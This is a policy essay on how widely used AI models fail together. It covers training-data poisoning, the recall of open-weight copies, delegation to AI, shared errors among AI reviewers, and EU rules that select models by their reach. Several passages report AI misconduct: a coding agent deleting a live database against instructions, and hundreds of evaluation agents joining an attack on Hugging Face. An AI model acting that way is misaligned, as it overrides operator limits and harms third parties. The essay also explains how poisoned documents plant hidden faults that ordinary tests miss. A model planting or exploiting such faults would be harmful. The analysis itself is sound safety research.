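Developers train language models on more web text than anyone could read, so someone could plant documents designed to give a model a hidden fault. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that large models were no safer from this than small ones, even though a given number of planted documents makes up a smaller share of a large model's training data.

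For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents to create a fault in each model, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found a similar pattern when fine-tuning finished models, so a company that adapts a sound base model can introduce a fault of its own.

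The faulty models produced nonsense in particular circumstances but otherwise behaved normally, so ordinary tests could miss the fault, both at the company that trained the base model and at every company that adapted it. If several developers collected the same bad documents from the web, their models could also acquire the same fault independently.

The largest of these models took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, a five-hundredth of the EU's main threshold, so the experiment cannot show what happens at the frontier. Anthropic describes the behaviours as simple and low-stakes, and more harmful ones might need more bad data. But among the models tested, larger ones were no less vulnerable than smaller ones. A regulator worried about this kind of fault would learn more from where a developer got its data than from how much compute it used.

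### Repair, recall and shutdown

The developer of a hosted model can repair it for all users at once, but can also cut off their access. A US order against Anthropic, issued in an unpublished letter on 12 June 2026, required export licences before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The National Law Review reports that this switched off the models for most of the world. A second letter on 26 June exempted some "trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

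For the affected customers, the order caused a perfectly correlated failure, even though neither model had malfunctioned. A foreign company whose product ran only on Fable would have lost access to the model for 19 days unless the company qualified for the exemption. The models were new, so probably few products depended on them yet. The same order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would have done far more damage.

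Running their own copies of a Qwen model protects companies from sudden decisions by the US or Chinese government, but it also makes a dangerous fault hard to remove. Developers of open-weight models usually have no record of who has copies, whereas car makers can recall faulty cars because registration records show who owns them.

The developer can still warn people publicly and replace the file. Since downloads are so concentrated, correcting the most popular models would protect many new users. Existing products would stay the same until their owners updated them, and some owners will have gone out of business or lost the staff who knew how the product worked.

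Faults are easiest to correct in large closed models, because developers run them on their own servers. These are also the models that compute thresholds are most likely to cover. Faults are hardest to correct in small open-weight models, most of which fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. However, companies also host some small models for customers and can correct faults in those centrally.

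### Five hundred products from one base model

Suppose 500 companies have each fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter open-weight model for purposes from customer service to programming, and the model's developer then discovers a serious fault in the original. The number of products that still have the fault depends on the kind of fault and on what each company trained its copy to do.

Fine-tuning works best against a fault that a company knows about and can train the model to avoid. Spracklen and colleagues took about 560,000 answers from their earlier tests, removed every invented package, and fine-tuned two small models on the cleaned answers. They then measured how often each model invented packages and how many standard programming problems it solved.

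| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages before fine-tuning | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Invented packages after fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| Problems solved before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| Problems solved after fine-tuning | 25.3% | 16.4% |

The repair stopped the DeepSeek model from inventing most of the false packages but also halved its ability to solve the problems, so many companies would refuse it. If 100 of the 500 accepted it, and every product recommended 10,000 packages a year and invented them at the DeepSeek model's rates, the total number of invented packages would fall from 807,000 to about 672,000, or by 17%. If all 500 products ran on one hosted model, its developer could cut the total to 133,000 with a single repair, but every product would then lose half its ability to solve the problems.

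A company that fine-tunes its copy for another purpose, such as a friendlier tone, has little reason to expect the fault to disappear. Gaps in the base model's knowledge are also likely to remain. Spracklen and colleagues note that fine-tuning generally does not improve a model's overall world knowledge, and all the models they tested on Python invented more packages when asked about recent topics. The 500 products could therefore be out of date in similar ways.

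Companies can partly make up for such gaps without changing the model. When the researchers gave CodeLlama a list of relevant real packages with each question, its rate of invented packages fell from 26.3% to 13.4%. The same method helped the DeepSeek model less, reducing its rate from 16.1% to 12.2%. Each company would also have to build and maintain this system itself.

Hidden faults from corrupted data are harder to predict. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the fault, but the speed varied and they could not explain why. They did not test whether the fault would survive the full training that turns a base model into a finished assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. A company could not rule out an inherited fault by testing its own product, because it would not know which circumstances trigger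 the fault.

It is also unclear how often the 500 products would misjudge the same people. The experiments with CLIP and RoBERTa suggest that fine-tuning a whole model makes shared failures less common than adding a classifier to an unchanged one. But each model in those experiments learned a different task. If 50 of the companies screened job applicants and all fine-tuned their copies on the same public collection of résumés, the copies might lose some of the base model's errors and acquire new ones that they all share.

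None of these experiments tracked known faults from one language model into hundreds of ordinary products. Researchers could do so by giving a base model several harmless faults, fine-tuning copies for typical commercial uses, and counting how many copies kept each fault. They would also need to check whether the copies failed on the same inputs. If each copy still failed on half of the questions that triggered the original fault, the copies might all fail on the same questions or on different ones.

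## Delegating decisions to AI on a large scale

If 500 products inherit a fault from one base model, the fault does little harm as long as people check what those products tell them. It does more harm if people have stopped checking, and the harm lasts longer if nobody can still do the work by hand. How much people still check, and whether they can still do the work, depends on delegation, which means letting an AI system make decisions or do tasks that people used to handle.

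Organisations often have good reasons to delegate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which automated systems found and repaired software vulnerabilities without human help. The finalists found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced acceptable repairs for 68% of those. The average cost was about $152 a task, and few companies could hire a security expert for that amount.

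### Structural risk

People often divide AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed a further category, structural risk, for cases where a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings in ways that push even careful people towards dangerous choices.

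Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway network before the First World War as a historical example. Its timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed reading, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

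An apparent accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The crash was still an accident in the ordinary sense, so the categories overlap. The idea is useful for understanding delegation because it raises the question of why organisations would hand over decisions that many of them would rather keep.

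### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition would force people to delegate decisions to AI. Humanity could then permanently lose control of its future, according to the paper, even if no AI system seizes power and AI capabilities never jump suddenly. The several steps of this argument require very different levels of AI capability.

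Large-scale delegation to AI starts with competition. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that does not, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. They may delegate to an AI system even if it is no better than a person. Kulveit and colleagues note that people already use AI widely for songs, stories and pictures because it is cheap and easy to personalise, even though the best human work is often better. Cheap, adequate systems are therefore enough for routine tasks, but handing over a company's investment decisions would take much stronger ones.

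People then stop preparing to do the work themselves, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment." Once a task looks likely to be automated, students have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it. Because this depends only on people expecting AI to do the task, it could leave a profession short of workers even if the expected system never arrived.

Next, institutions come to need people less. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and states depend on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than elections to keep institutions serving human interests. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens. This step requires the most capable AI. A small model that answers refund requests may eliminate some jobs, but a government could stop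 needing its citizens only if AI could do most of the work in the economy and staff much of the army and police.

Finally, people's ability to correct these problems weakens. Strikes become less effective if an employer can replace the strikers, as do protests if a government can predict and disperse them. Laws drafted by AI might become too complex for citizens to follow. Attempted fixes can also create new problems. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on a government that no longer depends on them. Some of these effects require only modest technology, such as a model that can keep a call centre open during a strike. Making the loss permanent across a whole society would again require systems that could replace people almost everywhere.

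Cheap systems could thus begin the process, but the argument that it poses an existential risk depends on very capable systems, whose developers would probably be above the compute thresholds. Even so, California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk would not cover it, because they require a single incident.

One objection is that labour's share of US income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation, because people moved into new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may be able to do the new work too. Their reply is a prediction, and the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

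If progress stalled while people were still essential for some tasks, those tasks might keep human labour valuable. In a simple economic model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise early in automation and collapse only later. So rising wages could occur in either a harmless outcome or the early part of a harmful one.

### Which models receive the decisions

There are two plausible accounts of which models organisations delegate decisions to. In the first, low prices lead them to use small models, because most decisions are routine and a company that makes millions of them will care about the cost of each. In the second, they give consequential decisions to the most capable models they can get, because mistakes could do serious harm.

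A calculation favours the second account for decisions that matter to the company itself. Suppose a small model decides wrongly in 2% of cases and a large one in 1%, and the large one costs a cent more per decision. Using the large model for 100 decisions costs the company an extra dollar and avoids one mistake on average. The company will choose the small model for sorting newsletters and the large one for approving insurance claims, where a mistake could cost it hundreds of dollars.

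But the company considers only its own losses. An employer who wrongly rejects one of 300 suitable applicants loses almost nothing, while the applicant may lose months of pay. Companies can therefore use the cheapest model available for decisions that seriously affect people. Similarly, when the Dutch tax agency's simple fraud algorithm wrongly flagged families, the families suffered most of the harm.

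Adoption figures for 2026 show that delegation is growing but are weak evidence about which account is right. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Larger companies are further along. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, so much of this delegation may still be shallow.

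Neither survey figure shows the size of the models involved. The growth of agents somewhat supports the capability account, because errors accumulate over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%. This may be one reason models with fewer than 15 billion parameters have been losing share on OpenRouter. A company could still use a large model to plan the work and small ones for the simple steps.

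Companies are likely to use strong models, some of which exceed the thresholds, for long, complex tasks and for decisions where a mistake would harm the company. They are likely to use cheaper models for routine decisions, including many that matter a great deal to other people. The evidence for this is mostly reasoning about incentives. To test it, researchers would need data on which models companies use for which tasks, and token counts and surveys of firms do not provide that.

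### When nobody can take over

Delegation also affects how long the effects of a failure last. Suppose a benefits office uses a hosted model to decide the 100 claims it receives each day, and loses access for 19 days, as long as the US order cut off most foreign users of Claude Fable 5. If the staff can still decide 60 claims a day by hand, 760 will be waiting when access returns. If nobody remembers how to decide them, 1,900 will be waiting. If the office can then decide 120 claims a day, 20 more than it receives, it will need 38 days to clear the smaller backlog and 95 to clear the larger one.

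A single office in trouble might borrow staff from its neighbours. If every office relied on the same model and it failed, none would have staff to lend. The loss of manual skills therefore matters more when failures are correlated. A company can make a reasonable decision to cut its reserve staff without seeing the full risk, because it assumes that help will be available elsewhere.

Staff who remain may also be out of practice. Ghanem cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed four decades ago that the more reliable the automation is, the less often people have to take over, and the less practised they are when they must. The cases left to them also tend to be the hardest.

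*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

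The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. It also covered only a few months, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice. But the doctors were experienced and the AI was a narrow image-recognition tool, so if the effect is real, people can lose skill by relying on a system far below the frontier.

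Some fallbacks are technical and much easier to keep. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite being told to change nothing. The company recovered the data from a stored copy.

### Whether people correct what models tell them

Even skilled people protect against a shared error only if they notice it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for evidence on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models of their time, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. By the usual formula, that average makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, though Spiro gives 1.3.

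As with the résumé ratings, these figures overstate how alike the models are, because Spiro subtracted the same outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not) from both models' forecasts. Two people who independently answered "about 50%" to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors. However, all three models did share a bias toward overestimating the likelihood of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

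Spiro then tested whether such errors had passed into human forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last group forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023, and checked whether the forecast had moved towards the models' answers.

The group's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers. But they had also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasts should when new information arrives, and the models' answers tended to lie in the same direction. After Spiro adjusted for this, a model answer 10 percentage points above the group's forecast was associated with an extra upward shift of only about 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

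This is weak evidence that people correct what models tell them. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The models were also considerably less accurate than Metaculus forecasters, so forecasters had little reason to copy them. A more basic problem is that many of the later forecasts may date from only two or three months after ChatGPT's release, before any of the three tested models existed. People might have copied similar errors from the original ChatGPT, but few had had much time to start relying on it.

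Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to be most biased on the same subjects as the models, such as technology. The comparison covers only five subjects, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, the models probably learned some of their biases from human writing. People would then find these errors especially hard to notice, because the errors would match what they already believed.

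Other research gives less reason to rely on human checking. Ghanem cites a controlled experiment in which people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure programs than people without one, but were more likely to believe their programs were secure. He also cites research showing that both experts and novices stop checking automated systems that are usually right, and that training does little to prevent this. Asking people to reach their own judgement before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, but uses up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

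### AI systems that check one another

Goel and colleagues found that models tend to judge similar models leniently. Ghanem extends this concern to the whole of software development, where one model may write a program, another review it for security flaws and a third test it. If all three have the same blind spots, together they may catch no more flaws than one would alone.

Ordinary rules about independence would not prevent this. A long-standing engineering standard, IEEE 1012, requires an independent checker to be separate from the developer in its technical work, management and finances. Two companies could meet all of these conditions while using the same model. Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence directly, with a formula that builds on earlier work on software reliability:

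chance that a flaw escapes = (average chance of a flaw × average chance of missing one) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the writing model is most likely to make a mistake on the same tasks where the reviewing model is most likely to miss it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programming tasks are hard. The writing model introduces a flaw in 30% of the hard tasks and 5% of the others, which makes 100 flaws. The reviewing model misses 60% of flaws in hard tasks and 10% in the others, or 20% averaged over all the tasks. It therefore misses 40 flaws, rather than the 20 that the averages suggest, because most of the flaws are in the hard tasks. Adding a testing model with the same miss rates would reduce the number to 22, compared with the four that the averages suggest.

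In this example, the extra checks still help, but far less than they appear to. Ghanem's paper is mainly an argument. He labels the claim a hypothesis and says nobody has directly measured whether AI writers, reviewers and testers fail together.

The closest evidence comes from a different arrangement, in which several models write the same program independently and the majority answer is used. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if failures were independent. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures coincided even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program had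 to accept, where a second opinion would be most useful.

Most of these models were small or medium-sized, and the stronger ones had more distinctive failures. This conflicts with what Kim, Goel and their colleagues found, which is that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. The studies used different tasks and measures, and Nogueira and colleagues excluded programs that failed a few basic tests. It is unclear whether frontier models would catch one another's mistakes better than small models do.

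Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. This time AI agents wrote it, and 48 versions passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million random inputs, at least two versions failed together, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake, even when different companies' agents had written them in different programming languages. AI agents share this weakness with human programmers, whose 1986 versions also failed together far more often than chance would predict.

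Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But one bad program caused more than half of the failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Most of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program. Voting is good at removing errors that a single program makes, but it cannot remove errors that most of the programs share.

Even repeated checks by one model can find different problems. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that the problems found in separate reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, so each review probably caught some that the other missed. Ghanem also recommends tools that do not learn from data, such as programs that detect memory errors or prove that code meets its specification. These tools do not share a language model's blind spots, but they cannot check whether the specification itself is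 right.

Agents that work together can also spread errors by influencing one another. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) say that companies usually build all their agents on the same base model because this is cheaper and easier to maintain. They warn that such agents may miss the same problems and then treat their agreement as confirmation. Their examples are hypothetical, such as five fraud-detection agents that all overlook a new kind of fraud.

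Agents running on frontier models can also fail together, as an incident in July 2026 showed. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, supposedly isolated from one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to an investigation that the research organisation METR published in August. A regulator who looked for this kind of failure only in small, cheap systems would have missed it.

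## Selecting models for oversight by their reach

Harms from wide use can come from a model of any size, so a regulator might lower the compute threshold until it covers the models people use most. It could instead select models by their reach, meaning how many people use them or are affected by them. The EU's AI Act already provides a way to do this.

### Lowering the compute threshold

The European Commission could lower the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law, because Article 51 of the AI Act lets it amend the figure. But to cover the five most downloaded small models discussed earlier, the threshold would have to be close to 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission already uses to identify general-purpose models. Nearly every general-purpose model would then be legally classified as having systemic risk, and the classification would no longer help regulators decide which models to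 examine first.

Many more developers would also be covered. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used, a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, which many start-ups and university groups could afford. Epoch AI counted only 12 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, and the number above 10^23 must be much larger. In August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These were only the companies that seemed to be behind on this one duty and had not been discussing it with the office.

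Most of the added models would have few users, since a tiny share of models receives about half of all downloads from Hugging Face. The threshold would also have to keep falling. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) analysed the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each date, Puri calculated the 25th-percentile size of all the models that had passed a given score. This size shrank about tenfold in a year for a score of 35%, and considerably for the four other scores Puri examined, which were between 30% and 50%.

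The training compute needed to score 35% probably fell by less than model size did, because developers often train small models on a lot of data. Puri also warns that some developers tune their models to do well on such tests.

Puri then estimated the computing power needed to run harmful campaigns using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. One campaign, based on a network of automated accounts from the time of the Brexit referendum, consisted of about 65,000 divisive posts over two weeks. Another sent about ten fraudulent emails to each of a company's 1,000 employees. Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be more than enough for any of the campaigns.

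Puri concludes that ordinary business and research workloads all needed more compute than any of the campaigns. The paper's assumptions do not seem to support this for the smallest workloads. Writing 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10^16 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. Puri estimates that a day of transcription at a 20-person call centre takes at most 10^14 operations. The conclusion seems better supported for larger workloads, such as predicting the structures of 559 proteins (10^17 to 10^18) or training a system that recommends advertisements (10^18 to 10^19). A limit low enough to prevent the posts would therefore still interfere with some useful work.

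All of these figures except the advertising system's measure the compute used to run models, so they apply to training thresholds only by analogy. But the difficulty is similar, because a small amount of compute is enough to do harm, and a great many harmless projects use as much or more.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate an individual model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(1)(b) allows this if the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of models that qualify through their high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute, and its types of input and output. They also include two measures of reach, the model's impact on the EU market and its number of registered end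 users.

The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The presumption settles only one criterion for designation, so the Commission still has to consider the others and decide whether the model's overall impact is equivalent.

The test works better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. A company that sells access to its model has a list of its customers, but the developer of an open-weight model usually does not know who runs it. A small Qwen model could therefore run inside 50,000 European companies without having 10,000 registered business users.

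Under Article 52, the Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protections for trade secrets. It can also update the criteria in Annex XIII, and could, for example, replace the number of registered business users with a measure that suits open-weight models better.

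As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its reach, or to have published the list. This is only weak evidence that it considers the route unusable, because it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times). Its early work has mostly concerned other problems. Besides the requests about training data, it questioned developers of some of the most advanced models about security and outside evaluations. In November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

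### Whether reach alone is enough in law

A company could challenge a designation based only on reach. Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at the frontier. The developer of a popular 8-billion-parameter model could argue that political bias and bad medical advice are not specific to such capabilities, since much weaker models produce both. On this reading, wide reach can increase a systemic risk but cannot create one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give some support to this reading, since they describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models.

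Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports the opposite reading. It would treat a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the same sentence begins by attributing systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities". A court can also use a recital to help interpret an article, but not to override it.

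The better argument for designating models by their reach comes from Article 51 itself, which is binding and refers to "capabilities or an impact". If a model needed frontier capabilities before its impact could count, the words "or an impact" would add almost nothing. A court would have to reconcile this wording with the definition in Article 3(65), and it is hard to predict which would prevail.

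The Commission could reduce the legal risk by starting with a model that has both wide reach and strong capabilities. Kimi K2.5, for example, is probably below the threshold despite its strong benchmark results. If such a model also had millions of European users, its developer would find it harder to argue that the Act was meant for other kinds of models. Even if that designation held up, it would be weak evidence that the Commission could designate a 2-billion-parameter model.

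### Counting the people who use a model

The Act does not explain how to measure a model's reach across all the companies that offer it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed a method in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, which they wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

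They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, for example by typing a question or uploading a document for analysis. The companies that make models available would do the counting. These include developers with their own chatbots, cloud companies that host other developers' models, and businesses that run a model for their employees. Each month, every company with enough users would report three figures for each general-purpose model it offers:

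- registered users who sent the model more than a set number of requests through a website or app;
- internet addresses that did the same without registering;
- customers who did the same from their own software, through an application programming interface (API).

The regulator would then add up the figures for each model across all companies. It would need reports from apps as well as cloud companies because one API customer may be a business with a million users of its own. Suppose a model has 3 million users on its developer's website and 4,000 API customers through a cloud company. One of those customers is a tutoring app with 2 million users. The developer and the cloud company would together report 3,004,000 users, and the app's report would bring the total to 5,004,000. Anyone who used both the website and the app would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to make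 little difference.

The method needs two thresholds. The first determines which companies must report. Röttger and colleagues suggest setting it in the thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. The second determines when a model's reach becomes relevant to designation, probably at millions of users. They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold, because nobody knows how users are spread across models.

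They reject downloads as a substitute, along with other public signs of popularity such as search volume and news coverage. A download count cannot show how many people in the EU used a model last month, or when its use fell back below a threshold. It also leaves out closed models. Surveys are limited because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model or version answered them. A regulator would also have to repeat a large survey every month or so.

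Monthly reports would fill part of the gap in the evidence on closed models. They would show how many people each company's smaller models serve, and the Commission could compare those totals with what it knows about training compute. They would also list companies that run a given open-weight model, so the regulator would know whom to warn if someone found a serious fault in it.

The reports would depend on companies' honesty. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties already rest on companies' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to check them. User counts may be even harder to check than compute, which a cloud provider can confirm from its records. A developer near the threshold might also spread its users across several slightly different versions of a model, so the regulator would need to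 decide when two versions are similar enough to count together.

Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand such reports. They consider it legally feasible to use reach in designating models, but they do not discuss the problem that Article 3(65) refers to high-impact capabilities.

### How serious the harms from reach are

Röttger and colleagues worry mainly about biases that gradually influence what people know and believe. A widely used model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, reinforce gender stereotypes in stories, favour American cultural norms or mislead people about climate change. They judge that these harms are probably less severe than those from dangerous frontier capabilities, since "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". But they say the harms are almost certainly happening already, because they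 arise from ordinary use and people use such models widely.

The second judgement is plausible but gives little indication of how much harm is occurring. Experiments have shown that biased models can shift opinions, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so it would be surprising if there were no effect. But Röttger and colleagues do not estimate its size. A regulator choosing between one more evaluation of a frontier model and one more study of a popular small one needs more than near-certainty that some harm exists.

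Their first judgement applies to gradual harms from bias. They do not consider a hidden fault that makes thousands of products fail on the same day. Such a failure would be unlikely to kill as many people as an engineered pandemic, but it could be much worse than a slow shift in opinion. The harm would depend on how many organisations rely on the model and whether they have a fallback, which a count of individual users does not measure.

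### What the count would miss

Röttger and colleagues deliberately exclude from a model's reach the people it affects who don't use it. They argue that the largest models would otherwise reach every internet user, because everyone sees some AI-generated text or images. This is sensible for measuring influence on opinion, but it leaves out many of the people a model could harm most. If 50 employers use one small model to screen 2 million job applicants, its reach by this definition is a few hundred recruiters. The Dutch tax agency's algorithm would also have had almost no reach, since only officials used it.

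A regulator could measure a model's reach by asking companies how many people it assessed for a job, loan or benefit in the past month. This count would leave out people who only read an AI-generated advertisement. Many organisations already keep records of such decisions. But a company that hosts a model usually cannot see what its customers decide, so the customers would have to report the numbers themselves.

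The study also does not try to measure use in critical settings such as hospitals, power grids and financial systems, which Röttger and colleagues acknowledge is another possible meaning of reach. Forty hospitals that use the same model to check prescriptions might have 8,000 staff users between them, a thousandth as many as a popular homework app, but a correlated failure in the hospitals would probably matter more than one in the app.

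They also exclude people who run a model on their own computer for personal use, because they expect too few of them to matter when the threshold is in the millions. That is probably right for large models today, but it may become less accurate if phones and laptops come with small models built in. In that case, the company that installs the model could report how many devices it sold.

The reporting threshold also leads to undercounting. Suppose 2,000 small companies each build a product on the same open-weight model and run it themselves, and each product has 4,000 users. The model serves 8 million people, but if only companies with at least 5,000 users have to report, its recorded reach is zero. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large companies to serve most users. If so, the undercount would be small overall, but it would be largest for models that many small businesses adapt, and faults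 in those models are the hardest to correct.

Fine-tuning adds to the problem. If each of the 2,000 companies has adapted its copy, a regulator could count one model with 8 million users or 2,000 models with 4,000 users each. The study does not settle this, although another in the same series proposes using the degree of behavioural change to decide when a modified model counts as new. For correlated failure, it would be more useful to count the users of every derivative of the base model, since derivatives can inherit its faults even when they otherwise behave differently.

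### Whether the duties would help

Designation brings the same duties as crossing the compute threshold. Röttger and colleagues examined whether these duties could apply to harms from a model's reach, using the third draft of the code of practice, which explains how to meet the duties. They found that most were general enough to apply to such harms. For example, the report a developer must write on its model could cover political bias as well as help with weapons.

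Some of the duties would do little. Protecting weights from theft is pointless if the developer has published them. Incident reports would miss gradual harms, because no single conversation with a slightly biased chatbot is an incident. The four types of risk that the draft singled out also came from frontier capabilities, and it mentioned discrimination and damage to democratic processes only as further risks to consider. Harmful manipulation, one of the finished code's four types, could cover some persuasion harms. The Brussels Times reports that providers must also address threats to fundamental rights.

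The most useful duty for addressing harms from reach would be to measure how a model behaves in ordinary use. A developer could test a popular small model on a large sample of typical medical questions and publish the error rate. It could also ask the same political question in hundreds of ways and check whether the answers lean in one direction. A regulator would need staff who understand both these tests and tests for dangerous capabilities, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this could strain its limited resources.

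Designation also places the duties on the model's provider, who cannot correct copies of an open-weight model that other companies run. If a regulator designated the model in the example above, it would still depend on 2,000 small companies to install the new version, and the Act's duties for models with systemic risk would generally not apply to those companies.

### Other ways to select by size or use

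The EU already applies a user threshold to one AI service. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to receive this status, which requires at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million users for ChatGPT's search function.

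The designation gives OpenAI four months to meet duties that suit gradual harms fairly well. The company must assess and reduce risks to elections, mental wellbeing and fundamental rights, pay for an annual independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data. The duties apply to the service, so OpenAI cannot avoid them by answering more questions with a smaller model. But an open-weight model in thousands of small products would never qualify, however many people used it in total. The law also covers only certain kinds of online service, and ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web.

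Another option is to regulate the largest developers as companies, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A law might, for instance, cover developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research and impose duties on their conduct as a whole. The proposal addresses frontier risk, but the approach could also reach popular small models. Alibaba and Meta made all five of the most downloaded small models discussed earlier, so a law that covered every model from those two companies would include all five.

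California's and New York's laws are not purely developer-based, because their revenue test applies only to companies that have already trained a model above the compute threshold. A purely developer-based law would miss a small company's model that became popular within weeks of release. It would also cover large companies' obscure models, unless it limited the extra duties to models with many users.

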